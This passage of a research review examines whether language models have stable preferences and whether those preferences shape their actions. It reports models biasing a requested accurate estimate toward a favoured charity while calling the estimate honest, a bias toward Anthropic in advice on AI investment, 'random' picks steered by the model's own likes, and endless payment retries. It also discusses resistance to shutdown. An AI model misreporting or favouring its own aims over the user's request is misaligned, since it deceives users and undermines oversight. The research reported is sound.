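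Denver is one of the clearest cases. It is the 19th largest city in the country, but it comes third, almost level with New York, in two of the rankings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B, which have a combined weight of 41 percent. In the ranking with the most weight, it comes 41st. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, meaning the model makes persistent mistakes about particular items.

One ranking with a very large error for Denver would produce much the same choices. A bell curve wouldn't fit those choices perfectly, because Denver tends to land near the top or near the bottom and seldom in between. But it would be misleading to say that a model has several orderings of 50 cities when only one city's position varies much.

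Chawla and colleagues suggest that several orderings reflect confusion when the questions are factual and a plurality of values when they are moral. The statistics alone don't support that distinction, because the method treats both kinds of question the same way. A better criterion is whether many items change rank together for a recognizable reason. The human orderings from the Moral Machine meet this criterion, because children, pregnant women, doctors and executives all change rank from one ordering to another. Gemma 3 12B's orderings don't obviously meet it. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that no independent evidence confirms the orderings, and that correlated errors could produce the same results.

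The paper's two methods also give conflicting results. If several orderings caused the violations of the strong condition, models with one ordering should show no excess violations. Yet on the Moral Machine, Gemma 4 31B, with an effective number of orderings of 1.00, had a larger median excess than GPT-OSS 20B, with 3.86. The gap is wider for half-lives, where OLMo 3 7B has one ordering and an excess of 7.7 percentage points, while DeepSeek-R1 has about four orderings and an excess of 2.1 points. Something other than a mixture of orderings must cause at least some of the violations. Unequal errors are an obvious candidate. The test itself is another, because it uses average win rates in place of the underlying scores, and the paper's justification for doing so works best when the scores are close together.

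### Where a hidden draw could happen

When the prompt stays the same, an ordering can change from one answer to the next only if something random selects it. In a model that reasons before it answers, this could happen during the reasoning, because the model samples its text word by word. An early sentence about protecting the young could steer the rest of the answer differently from one about obeying traffic signals.

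It is harder to see how this would work in a model that answers immediately. Such a model computes a probability for each option and then samples once, so it has no earlier random step at which to select an ordering. Its choice rates might still look like a mixture of orderings, because it learned from text by people who disagree. Chawla and colleagues claim only that models behave as if they had several orderings.

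Most of this evidence comes from separate questions, so it can't show whether answers change together. Researchers could test that by asking for two choices in one reply, for example a child against an executive and a pregnant woman against a doctor. Suppose a model saves the child in 60 percent of replies and the pregnant woman in 60 percent. If it draws one ordering per reply, and that ordering puts either vulnerable or high-status people first, it will save both in 60 percent of replies. If each person's utility has its own independent error, it will save both in 36 percent.

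The two dilemmas should have no person in common, because a random error in the child's utility would affect every choice that involves the child. The experimenters would also need to account for models that try to match their own first answer. Sorting a model's written reasoning by the considerations the model mentions, as Chawla and colleagues propose, would avoid that problem.

### A test of moral choices

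If a model's choices came from several orderings in fixed proportions, they would always satisfy the inequality given earlier. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested the inequality on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used short descriptions of seven kinds of wrongdoing, such as physical cruelty, unfairness and disloyalty, and asked which of two was morally worse. They wrote six sets of descriptions, from the most to the least severe, and presented each set with the options in both orders. Across the five models, this gave 60 sets of answers, each covering 21 pairs.

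The models had to reply with a single digit, so the researchers could read off the probability that each model gave to "1" and to "2" instead of estimating choice rates from repeated answers. This removes sampling error, but they had to switch off the models' reasoning to do it.

In 36 of the 60 sets, the choices satisfied weak stochastic transitivity, meaning that a single ranking agreed with every majority choice. Chance would produce far fewer, since only 0.24 percent of the possible patterns of majority choices among seven items contain no cycle. But the models usually followed the ranking loosely, and they chose the higher-ranked option at least 90 percent of the time in every pair in only 8 sets.

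The other 24 sets contained majority cycles, which rule out a single ordering even with unequal errors. These cycles are better evidence against the Thurstonian model than the strong-condition violations that Chawla and colleagues counted.

Models with several orderings did worse still, since only 13 of the 60 sets were compatible with any mixture of orderings in fixed proportions. The Thurstonian model is a special case of such a mixture, so it can fit at most those 13. Wasson and colleagues conclude that when these language models choose transitively, one ranking usually describes their choices better than several. But the chance of error must be allowed to vary from pair to pair in ways that no set of noisy utilities would produce.

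The mixture test is very strict when a model answers confidently. Suppose a model picks *x* over *y* 99 percent of the time, *y* over *z* 99 percent of the time, and *x* over *z* 97 percent of the time. These choices almost always follow one ranking, but they fail because 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.97 = 1.01, which is more than the limit of 1. Each test covers 35 triples, and one failure of this size is enough to reject the whole set. GPT-5.2 met the 90 percent standard in six sets but passed the mixture test in only five, so at least one set of firm and fully ranked choices failed. Measuring how far each set lay from the nearest mixture would give a fairer picture.

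Some of the failures probably come from the order of the options. In 26 of 30 cases, reversing the order changed the ranking or the pattern of cycles. In one set, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked physical cruelty as the worst of seven wrongs, but as the second least bad when the options were reversed. Most of the other wrongs also moved to the opposite end of the ranking. A habit of favoring the first option could cause this. If the wrongs always appeared in the same sequence, a model that always answered "1" would produce a perfectly consistent ranking, and reversing the options would reverse that ranking.

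Averaging hides much of this. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's twelve sets, four of the five models had a single ranking and also passed the mixture test. Gemini passed it even though none of its twelve sets did. An average of mixtures is also a mixture, so averaging can turn a failure into a pass but can't turn a pass into a failure. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok, the average ranking didn't match the ranking from any individual set.

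For the 2025 results, Mazeika and colleagues averaged each choice over both orders of the options before fitting utilities. Averaging is reasonable if a model uses the first letter to express indifference, as they argue. But a good fit to the averages doesn't show that the model's choices were coherent in either order alone.

### Changing the task

A model could also have several orderings without any hidden draw, if its task determines which one it uses. An observer who knows the task can then predict the ordering, whereas with a hidden draw she can predict only the odds of each. Tests that keep the prompt fixed can't detect that the model has several orderings, because each one may be perfectly coherent within its own context.

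In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether models have one noisy preference ordering or several by changing the deployment context, the task in which a choice is embedded. They collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model answered the same questions with no task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. It could reason for up to 768 tokens about what to write before choosing A or B. The main patterns also appeared when the models had to answer immediately.

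In one experiment, five models compared 15 countries on six questions. Four of the questions were subjective, such as which country has "better vibes" or cooler people. The other two were which country is more democratic and which has a higher life expectancy. Ten pairs of contexts for each model and question gave 300 comparisons between contexts. The models' choices differed significantly in 37 percent of these comparisons, compared with about 5 percent expected by chance.

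Compared with their own averages, all five models also shifted toward countries of the Global South when writing a video script and toward the Global North when they had no task. Random error wouldn't move five models the same way. A study that used only the question without a task would therefore measure each model near the northern end of its range.

The other experiment repeated the 2025 method with 50 outcomes. The broad ordering of outcome categories stayed much the same across contexts, but rankings within categories varied substantially. The median change in the rate at which models traded one outcome for another was a factor of 2.47. For example, if a model valued one life in one region as much as two in another, a typical change of context would change the two to about five or to less than one.

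Such a large change in exchange rates can come from a fairly small change in utilities. In the 2025 study, the utility of saving lives rose roughly with the logarithm of the number saved. If that holds here, a factor of 2.47 corresponds to the difference in utility between saving 10 people and saving 25, which is about a fifth of the difference between saving 10 and saving 1,000. A model can therefore keep its broad priorities in every context while its exchange rates vary widely.

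The new results are also compatible with the 2025 study's robustness checks, none of which gave the model a different purpose for its answer. Trhlik and colleagues found that changing the purpose had much larger effects than paraphrasing the question or changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

### Does the task change the preference or the question?

A model that is writing a Reddit post may be choosing what such a post would say, just as a person can say what a friend would prefer without sharing the preference. Trhlik and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that their contexts, unlike instructions to play a character, don't change who the model is supposed to be. This is more convincing for the news article than for the video script, which the model has to write in the first person as the user who will deliver it.

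Context also changed answers to the factual questions. On democracy and life expectancy, 31 percent of the comparisons between contexts were significant, against 40 percent for the subjective questions. The average gap between northern and southern countries moved by only 0.4 places in the ranking on the factual questions, compared with 1.9 on the subjective ones. A model's view of which country has the higher life expectancy shouldn't depend on whether it is writing an essay or a script, so some of the effect must come from how context changes the model's answers in general rather than from a separate set of values for each context.

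Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five, was also the most sensitive to context. Its choices differed significantly in 33 of 60 comparisons, compared with 15 for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, and 20 to 22 for the other three. Five models from different developers provide only weak evidence of a trend. Part of the difference may also be statistical, because random variation in an erratic model's answers can hide a shift that the same test would detect in a steadier model.

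The trend, if real, is compatible with the rise in coherence that Mazeika and colleagues found. A more capable model could answer more consistently within each context and also respond more to differences between contexts. Measurements in a single context would then show growing coherence even as the orderings in different contexts became less alike.

### The argument over a single utility function

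Soon after the 2025 study appeared, its first author, Mantas Mazeika, discussed this problem online with a critic who writes as nostalgebraist. The study had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries far more than lives in others. Nostalgebraist thought the model might be treating the options as two pieces of news rather than as a choice about whom to save. When he reworded the question to make clear that exactly one of the two outcomes would happen, the gaps between countries became much smaller. He took this as a reason to doubt that the models have one utility function that applies in every context.

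Mazeika replied that a different wording can describe a different state of the world, so the utilities needn't match. This is a fair point, as an example from nostalgebraist shows. News that someone in Nigeria has recovered from malaria is simply good, but the same news about someone in the United States, where malaria is rare, might be a sign of an outbreak. An agent with a single, stable ordering could welcome the news from Nigeria more and still value the two lives equally.

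But Mazeika also agreed that the models have no single utility function. As an example, he said that letting a model reason before it answered brought the exchange rates between lives much closer to one. He compared this to the difference between a person's quick and considered judgments, and argued that the models still have utilities in a meaningful sense, but that these depend on how much the models can think.

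His point about wording is harder to apply to the later experiments, because Trhlik and colleagues kept the outcome descriptions the same and changed only the task around them. A model could still infer something about the world from being asked for a Reddit post, but it is hard to think of an inference that would more than double the number of lives in one region that it treats as equal to one life in another.

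## Tests of whether elicited preferences guide behavior

Critics of the 2025 study object that stating a preference for an outcome is different from acting to bring it about. Defenders can reply that preferences about hypothetical cases still matter, because people ask language models for advice on questions nearly as abstract as the study's, and a model that ranks some people's lives above others' might apply that ranking if someone let it allocate medicine.

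Researchers can test whether a model would act on a preference it states. The free-text questions in the 2025 study fall between stating a preference and acting on it, because the models had to answer in their own words but their answers didn't affect any painting. Later experiments have examined how well models work, which tasks they pick, what they tell users, and how long they keep trying when something goes wrong.

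### Writing for a cause

Zhou and Ackerman asked whether models write better when success would bring about something they like. They tested seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first repeated the 2025 method on four lists of outcomes. Three lists described saving various numbers of animals, people of different religions, or people of different nationalities. The fourth contained political proposals.

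These models had coherent preferences by the standards of the 2025 study. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of choices on new pairs, and at least 88.9 percent for every combination of model and list. The utilities were almost perfectly correlated with the number of lives saved.

The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in the outcome. One outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which text was better without seeing the outcomes.

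This produced 8,400 pairs of texts. The judges declared no winner in more than half of them. In the rest, the text for the liked outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, which is hardly different from chance. The same method easily detected other influences on quality:

| Comparison | Wins for the text named first | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Liked outcome against disliked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6 |
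| Plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8 |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7 |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3 |
| Liked outcome against a standard good cause | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4 |

Across the 28 combinations of seven models and four tasks, the plea for effort clearly improved the writing in 25, while the liked outcome did so in none.

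Finding zero clear effects is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each combination had only about 138 pairs with a winner and Zhou and Ackerman used a strict threshold to account for running 28 tests at once. In a typical combination, the liked side had to win roughly 64 percent of the time to count as a clear effect. The pooled figure is more informative. The top of its confidence interval is 3.6 points above an even split, while the plea for effort produced a shift of 26.8 points. So if liking an outcome improves a model's writing at all, the average effect is probably less than a seventh as large as that of asking for effort.

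### Could the models already have been doing their best?

Developers train language models to do good work on every request, so a model might have no extra effort left to give to a cause it likes. Zhou and Ackerman checked for this in the effort experiment, where both prompts promised money for a treatment at a children's hospital but only one included a plea. Texts written without the plea usually lost to texts written with it. The texts for liked outcomes were no better than those written without the plea, even though the models could evidently improve on them.

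This rules out the simplest form of the objection, but a plea for effort may also change what the model thinks the user wants. The plea lengthened reports on technical failures by about 66 words on average and led the models to use rarer words, and the judges tended to favor both changes. A model could have been doing its best with and without the plea, but interpreting the assignment slightly differently. Being told that a sponsor will save some elephants, by contrast, gives the model no reason to think that anyone wants a longer essay.

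Models may also have learned to work equally well for everyone, just as a surgeon can like one patient more than another and operate on both with the same care. Their writing would then be equally good for every cause, however strong their preferences were. But this explanation does little to support the risk argument, which depends on preferences that can override what developers trained a model to do. In this experiment, models did no better work for the prospect of saving 1,000 people than for a competition with nothing at stake.

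Models wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. The sponsor's promise therefore had some effect on their work, which makes it less likely that the models ignored the sponsor or didn't believe in it.

It is less clear why harmful outcomes affected the models' behavior when disliked ones didn't. A trained aversion to helping with harm seems a better explanation than low utility. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid. These causes may also rank far below everything in the main experiment, where many of the "disliked" outcomes were still good, such as saving one person instead of a thousand. However, most models' least favorite political proposals included a nationwide ban on abortion, and a wider utility gap between two proposals didn't reliably give the liked one a larger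 advantage. Zhou and Ackerman did not place the harmful causes on the models' utility scales, but researchers could test the low-utility explanation by having each model rank these causes together with the other outcomes.

The null result also held in some smaller tests. Letting the models reason before they wrote their essays made no difference. On a set of programming problems, the models solved 57.7 percent when an outcome they liked depended on their performance, 59.5 percent when an outcome they disliked did, and 57.3 percent with no incentive. But the experiments left out the most capable models of 2026 because of their cost, so they can't show whether preferences start to affect the quality of work in more capable models.

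Slama and colleagues (2026) examined a wider range of behavior in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, models gave donation advice that matched their preferences, and their refusals followed a similar pattern, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. This is consistent with the null result on writing. Recommending a charity is a choice between outcomes, much like the questions in the 2025 study, so a model can use the same ranking for both. Writing a better translation to benefit that charity would require the ranking to affect a quite different process.

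### Choosing a task and then doing it

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) studied revealed rather than stated preferences by having 20 models from ten developers carry out whichever task they picked.

One experiment used Quora-style questions. The researchers took 180 real questions in nine categories, such as troubleshooting and relationship advice. They added 20 "leisure" questions by letting models write about anything and then inventing questions that would call for those texts. Each model saw 900 pairs, and for each pair it named the question it preferred and answered it. Another experiment used professional assignments from the GDPval benchmark as the options. To save money, the researchers cut off the models' work on these after 300 tokens, but they didn't tell the models this before the choice.

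Nearly all of the models liked leisure questions best, and they generally preferred explaining concepts to recommending products or making ethical judgments. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. Having an unwelcome answer lowered a question's Elo rating by about 310 points, which means the models would choose it only about 14 percent of the time over an otherwise identical question.

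In a third experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures. They chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative, even when the tedious and creative outputs were the same length. This difference was larger in more capable models, with a correlation of 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering.

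Wang and colleagues also repeated the 2025 tests of coherence. They measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. On the Quora-style questions, more capable models had fewer preference cycles (correlation of −0.67) and stronger preferences (0.51). So the trend that Mazeika and colleagues reported for hypothetical outcomes also appears when models have to do what they choose.

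Part of the trend comes from models that favor options listed in one position. In the GDPval experiment, when two options were otherwise equal, Llama 3.3 70B's odds of picking the first were about 257 times its odds of picking the second. Without the six most biased models, the correlation between capability and cycles on the Quora-style questions was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. For GDPval, excluding seven biased models left a correlation of −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

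Wang and colleagues think the unfiltered results are more representative, because a model with cyclic choices is incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for judging whether someone could exploit the model, but less helpful for judging whether capable models are acquiring goals, because a model can score as more coherent just by no longer favoring the first option.

The experiment also had no separate questionnaire, so it doesn't show that a model's stated ranking of tasks predicts which ones it takes on. We can't tell whether a model would have picked the same questions if it had known that it would never have to answer them.

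A more basic limitation is that these preferences are about what the model writes next, while step 3 of the risk argument requires preferences about the state of the world.

Wang and colleagues suggest that many of the preferences are emergent, meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. They acknowledge that they couldn't test where the preferences came from because they had no access to models before post-training. The researchers built the leisure questions to call for the kind of text that models produce when left alone, so a model might pick them just because it is already likely to write the answers.

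Other work that Wang and colleagues cite found less consistency between what models state and what they do. Yamin and colleagues (2026) found only moderate coherence between stated and revealed preferences. Huang and colleagues (2026) found that different models state nearly the same values but often depart from them in their behavior.

### Four rooms and a price of entry

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, did measure stated preferences separately. They studied Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and were mainly interested in whether such systems could have welfare. They first asked each model what it would like to talk about, posing three versions of the question 100 times each. Claude Opus 4 often named consciousness, understanding and creativity.

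Each model then explored a virtual building with four rooms, each holding 20 letters. The letters in one room were about the topics the model had named. The other rooms contained coding problems, repetitive chores, and criticism of the model. After touring all four rooms, the model could move between them and read whatever it liked.

In some sessions the model could move freely. In others, the researchers began charging for entry after four letters: 20 coins for the favorite topics, 10 for coding or chores, and 2 for the criticism. In a third set, entering a room earned coins, with 2 for the favorite topics and 20 for the criticism. Animal researchers use similar trade-offs to find out how much an animal wants something. Each model completed ten sessions of each kind, for a total of 90 across all models.

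Tagliabue and Dung found that what the models said they liked correlated reliably with what they did, though more strongly for some models and conditions than for others. This bears more directly on the risk argument than the Quora-style experiment does, because the researchers elicited the preferences in one setting and observed the behavior in another. But all three models came from one company, and the preferences were again about topics of conversation. The models could also see a record of their own recent actions, so a few early visits to one room might have made later visits to it more likely.

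The same researchers gave models a 42-item questionnaire about well-being and sometimes added irrelevant demands, such as putting a flower emoji after every word. These demands generally changed the answers, though not purely at random. This is a reason for caution about treating any single set of self-reports as a model's real preferences.

### Estimates that land on the right side

The clearest signs that outcomes affect models' behavior come from tasks in which the user asked for something else. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which a model's values change its answers against the user's wishes.

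In one task, a user asks for the most accurate possible estimate of an obscure quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentions a bet with a friend, under which the user will donate to a good cause if the estimate is above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Another version swaps the two causes. The threshold is the median of the model's estimates without the bet, so a model that ignored the bet should send the donation to the good cause about half the time.

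If *p* is the share of estimates on the good side, averaged over both versions of the prompt, the bias is

bias = 2(*p* − 0.5).

The bias is 0 for a model that ignores the bet and 1 for a model whose estimates are always on the good side. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 had a bias of about 0.8, which means about 90 percent of their estimates were on the good side. GPT-5.6 had a bias of 0.16, with 58 percent of its estimates on the good side.

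In one run, the good cause would receive the money if Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the total number of giraffe spots at below 40 million. According to a summary of its reasoning, the model first estimated 54 million, then lowered the number of spots per giraffe several times, from about 450 to about 300, and stopped at a total of 36 million. While doing this, it repeatedly described its estimate as honest. Other models, such as Qwen3.6 35B, often wrote openly in their reasoning that they should aim for the side of the threshold that benefited the good cause.

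This resembles goal-directed behavior more than anything in the 2025 study. The model changes its output until it would bring about a certain outcome, even though the user asked for accuracy. The results may differ from those of the writing competition because the estimate directly determines where the money goes, and choosing 300 spots instead of 450 takes no extra skill or work.

But the task doesn't tie the behavior to an elicited preference. Betley and colleagues inferred the value from the bias it was supposed to explain, a kind of circularity Ngo objected to. The prompt also labels one cause good and the other bad, so the model could favor the good cause without having its own ranking. It may partly be trying to please the user, who presumably wants the good cause to win. In a variant where the estimate decided only whether the user or the friend would pick the charity, Claude models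 still leaned toward the user, though less strongly.

Some of the other biases varied by developer. When a user was considering investing in an AI company and asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst, Claude models gave lower probabilities if the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no such bias toward OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. Betley and colleagues point out that Anthropic trains Claude on a document that discusses the company's mission and commercial success, which may explain the difference. If so, the document produced a bias that Anthropic didn't ask for, since it also tells Claude not to favor the company's interests when helping users.

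### Random choices that follow stated preferences

Another experiment by Betley and colleagues avoids the circularity. Models rated 100 leisure activities in Los Angeles from 0 to 100 by how much they liked each one. In separate conversations, a group of friends asked the model to settle an argument by picking one of two activities completely at random. If the model picked at random, its ratings would not predict its picks.

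For GPT-5.5, the correlation between an activity's rating and how often the model picked it was 0.82. When the researchers gave the model a tool that returned the current time to the microsecond, the correlation was still 0.53. The model could have decided in advance that an even last digit meant the first activity, but it often chose its rule after seeing the number. The correlation fell to 0.14 with a tool that flipped a coin, where heads naturally means the first option.

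Preferences that a model states in one conversation can predict what it does in another, even when the user has asked it to set them aside. This is roughly the evidence that Ngo's objection called for. An important weakness is that the models may have been choosing what was good for the user. Activities with low ratings tended to be risky, costly or controversial, and when the models were asked separately how good each activity would be for the user, their answers correlated highly with their own likes. The likes usually predicted the picks better, but Betley and colleagues couldn't rule out that concern for the user explained the picks.

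Some models became less biased with more reasoning, which is harder for a defender of the risk argument to explain. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were clearly biased in their random picks at lower reasoning settings, but not at the highest one. Several Claude models were also less biased in the giraffe task at the highest setting, and newer models generally showed less bias across model families. If the models were pursuing these preferences as goals, more reasoning should help them do so more effectively. The results fit better with models that try to follow the instruction but need time to correct a leaning. The random picks at the highest setting had no bias left to hide, which counts against the objection that a clever agent would hide its preferences better.

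Betley and colleagues note that many of the biases are small, and they don't claim that models pursue these values in every context.

### Trying harder for some recipients

One of their exploratory experiments seems to contradict the null result on writing. The researchers told Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to send some bitcoin to a named recipient, using a tool that always returned an error, and counted how many times each model tried before giving up. Separately, they asked each model to rate from 0 to 100 how much it would like a donation to that recipient.

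All three models put in more effort for some recipients than for others, and they tended to put in more for the recipients they preferred. The correlation between preference and effort was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only about fifteen recipients per model, a correlation below about 0.5 could easily be due to chance. Only Claude's result is clearly above that level.

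The two experiments may have produced different results because they measured different kinds of effort. A model writing a translation has some idea of what a good one looks like and can aim for it whatever cause the work would benefit. A model isn't told how many times to retry a failed payment, so its preferences have more room to affect that decision. The transfer also helps the recipient directly, whereas the essay would help only if it won a competition. Finally, the payment experiment used more capable models than Zhou and Ackerman could afford to test.

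Caution could also produce the correlation without any wish to help particular recipients. GPT-5.5 refused outright in 47 of 50 attempts to have it send money to the Trump campaign, and just as often for a Democratic Party fund. The researchers excluded refusals from the count, but a model that is uneasy about a payment might try once or twice and then treat the error as a reason to stop. Its unease would probably also lower its rating of the recipient. The harmful causes in the writing competition could similarly have made models less willing to help.

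An experiment could separate the two explanations by using only recipients that no developer would have trained a model to be wary of. If a model rated an elephant charity well above a library and kept trying longer for the charity, caution would be a poor explanation. Giving the same models both the payment task and the writing task would show whether the kind of effort or the choice of models explains why the results differed.

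### Predicting play in games

None of these experiments used a complete utility function to predict a model's actions, which should be possible if the function guides them. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* comes closer. The researchers used only questionnaire-style answers to estimate how much models cared about their own payoff, their partner's payoff, inequality between the two, and the effect on the environment. They then used these weights to predict what the models would do in games.

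They limited the comparison to the final round of each game. In earlier rounds, a selfish player might cooperate because it expects its partner to cooperate in return, so its choices depend on how far ahead it plans as well as on its preferences. In the last round, there are no later rounds to plan for, so a player should choose the outcome it prefers.

The predictions still didn't match the models' actual choices. The mismatch was most consistent for the models' own payoffs, while for the partner's payoff and the environment it depended on the game and the model. This matters for step 4 of the risk argument, which is about agents that gather resources for themselves. The mismatch isn't reassuring in itself, because the models might be greedier or more generous than their questionnaire answers implied. But it means that a utility function fitted to such answers is a poor guide to how much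 a model will take for itself.

A model doesn't need a stable ranking of outcomes to do damage, however. In the payment experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro was most persistent when it could choose the recipient. In 68 percent of those runs, it kept trying until the researchers stopped it, after about 149 attempts. A model that worked on a harmful assignment with the same persistence could be dangerous even if no single utility function described its behavior in other contexts.

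## Which side gains from noise and which from context-bound orderings

If the inconsistencies are noise, a language model has one ordering of outcomes with random error around it. Step 2 of the risk argument then looks strong, because the single utility function behind the errors should become clearer as models improve. If the orderings are instead context-bound, no such function exists. That favors the critics of the argument, though less than it first appears, because a model with several orderings can still be dangerous.

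### If the inconsistencies are noise

A model can reduce random errors by answering the same question several times and going with the majority. If it picks the outcome it ranks higher in 80 percent of its answers, a majority of five answers will favor that outcome 94 percent of the time, and a majority of 21 will do so 99.9 percent of the time. Step 1 is therefore plausible on this reading, because an agent that kept losing money through random errors could easily reduce them.

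Step 2 then mostly follows. As the errors shrink, the model's choices between guaranteed outcomes approach those of an agent with a fixed utility function. To maximize expected utility, its choices between gambles would also have to satisfy independence. Smaller errors don't ensure that, since a model could violate independence in the same way every time.

Errors also tend to cancel out when an agent makes many decisions. Suppose a model makes 1,000 small decisions, each of which helps either project X or project Y, and it favors X only 60 percent of the time. X will lead by about 200 decisions, and chance will rarely change that lead by more than about 60. An agent with one noisy ordering would still push the world in one direction if that ordering guides its actions.

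It is less certain that errors shrink with capability on the tasks that matter most. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked models the same questions at least 30 times and split their errors into bias, a consistent lean toward a particular wrong answer, and variance, the scatter from one answer to the next. On easy exam questions, variance made up a smaller share of the error in larger Qwen3 models (up to 32 billion parameters). On the hardest questions, its share stayed level or rose with model size, though that trend was noisy. The share also grew as frontier models reasoned for longer or took more actions in a coding task. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of very capable AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

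A defender of the risk argument can reply that the random share of a model's error may rise while the amount of random error falls. If a small model's error is 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, and a larger model's error is 0.10, of which 0.05 is variance, the random share has doubled from 25 to 50 percent, but the random error has halved. The study also measured mistakes on tasks with a target answer, and there is no target answer when a model chooses between a forest and a painting. The results therefore only slightly weaken step 2 for short, simple choices, but they make it more doubtful for long tasks, where an agent could do the most harm.

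Step 3 remains open if the inconsistencies are noise, because shrinking error may only mean that models answer more consistently. Ben could answer questions about Ana's evenings more reliably every year without changing how he spends his own. The writing competition's null result fits that possibility.

The noise reading supports the argument for risk most, but even if step 3 holds, it also gives some reason to worry less about step 4, because it would make the danger easier to find. Researchers would find the same ordering wherever they measured it. Unless the model hid its preferences, they could learn from a questionnaire whether it ranked its own survival above human lives, retrain it if it did, and expect the change to hold in its other work.

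### Two orderings and a dollar a swap

If today's models have different preference orderings in different contexts, step 2 fails for them. Step 1 gives a reason to think this might change, because switching between orderings can waste resources.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B when it is writing a news article and B to A when it is writing a forum post. In each context, it will pay $1 to swap the item it has for the one it prefers. It begins with B and $10. A trader asks it for a news article and offers A, so it pays $1 to swap. The trader then asks for a forum post and offers B, and it pays another $1. It now has B again, but only $8. After five such rounds, it has no money left. Anyone who can send a request to a language model can change its context, so the trader needs no special access.

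More consistent answers make this loss larger. Suppose the agent's answer matches its ordering for the current context with probability *p*, and it pays $1 whenever its answer favors the item it doesn't have. If the contexts alternate, it pays when two successive answers are both correct or both wrong, which happens with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². An agent with one noisy ordering pays when exactly one of two successive answers is wrong, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*).

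| Chance that an answer matches the ordering | Average loss per offer, one noisy ordering | Average loss per offer, two opposed orderings |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 90% | $0.18 | $0.82 |
| 99% | $0.02 | $0.98 |

Steadier answers therefore make an agent with one preference ordering harder to exploit, but they make an agent that switches between two orderings easier to exploit. If capable agents stop making exploitable choices, as predicted in step 1, they will have to stop switching like this. They could do so by adopting a single ordering, but another policy would also work.

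### A veto for each ordering

The agent could adopt a rule of swapping only when both of its orderings rank the result higher. It would then keep B in both contexts, because the ordering for context 2 ranks B above A. If it had started with A, it would have kept A. It loses nothing in either case, and it can still accept improvements. If both orderings rank C above B even after the $1 fee, it pays for C. No series of such trades can return it to B with less money, because every trade moves it up in both orderings, and both rank B with less money below B.

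John Wentworth once argued that an agent can be inexploitable without having a single utility function. *Why Not Subagents* recounts his view that any inexploitable system with incomplete preferences can be seen as a committee of utility maximizers. His example was a financial market. Each trader can refuse a deal, and which deals the market as a whole accepts depends on which traders have grown rich over time. Nobody can pump money out of the market, yet it has no utility function of its own.

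The veto works only if both orderings influence the model's choices in both contexts. On the simplest version of the context-bound reading, each ordering applies only in its own context. If the forum-post ordering has no influence while the model writes a news article, nothing stops the model from giving up B.

The forced-choice studies can't show whether models apply such a veto, because the model doesn't start with either option and can't decline to choose. Researchers could test for it by giving a model an item in one context and offering to exchange it in another. A model with a veto would keep the item more often than it would choose that item when starting with neither.

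### An agent with only one job

Someone worried about AI risk could answer that switching contexts hardly matters if an agent works in only one. A company might use a model only to manage its investments. If the model's ordering in that context is coherent, ranks states of the world and guides what the model does, then the risk argument applies within that job, even if the model would rank outcomes differently while writing a school essay.

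This is a good reply, but few jobs consist of a single context. Trhlik and colleagues found different orderings for tasks as similar as a news article and a school essay. A model managing investments would write reports, code and emails, and each might bring out a different ordering. A fixed context may not guarantee coherence either, since some of the inconsistencies Chawla and colleagues found remained when the wording and the order of options were fixed.

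The dangerous moments in step 4 are also likely to be unusual. For the argument to work, the chess robot must still value chess when an engineer reaches for its plug. An investment model that learns it is about to be replaced is no longer in an ordinary trading situation, so we can't assume its trading preferences would determine what it does next. In one example from Hägele and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response to a question about disconnection in nearly every sample. That is only one question, but a model with a firm preference ordering for such moments should have answered more consistently.

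### Whether the orderings would merge

A model with several orderings today might end up with one after more training or reflection. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved what a coherent merger would have to look like. He was asking how a society should combine its members' preferences, but the mathematics applies equally well to several orderings inside one agent. His theorem assumes that:

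- each original ordering fits expected utility
- the merged ordering also fits expected utility
- if every original ordering is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the merged one.

The merged utility is then a weighted sum of the original utilities, plus a constant that affects no choice. For two orderings,

U(*x*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*u*₂(*x*).

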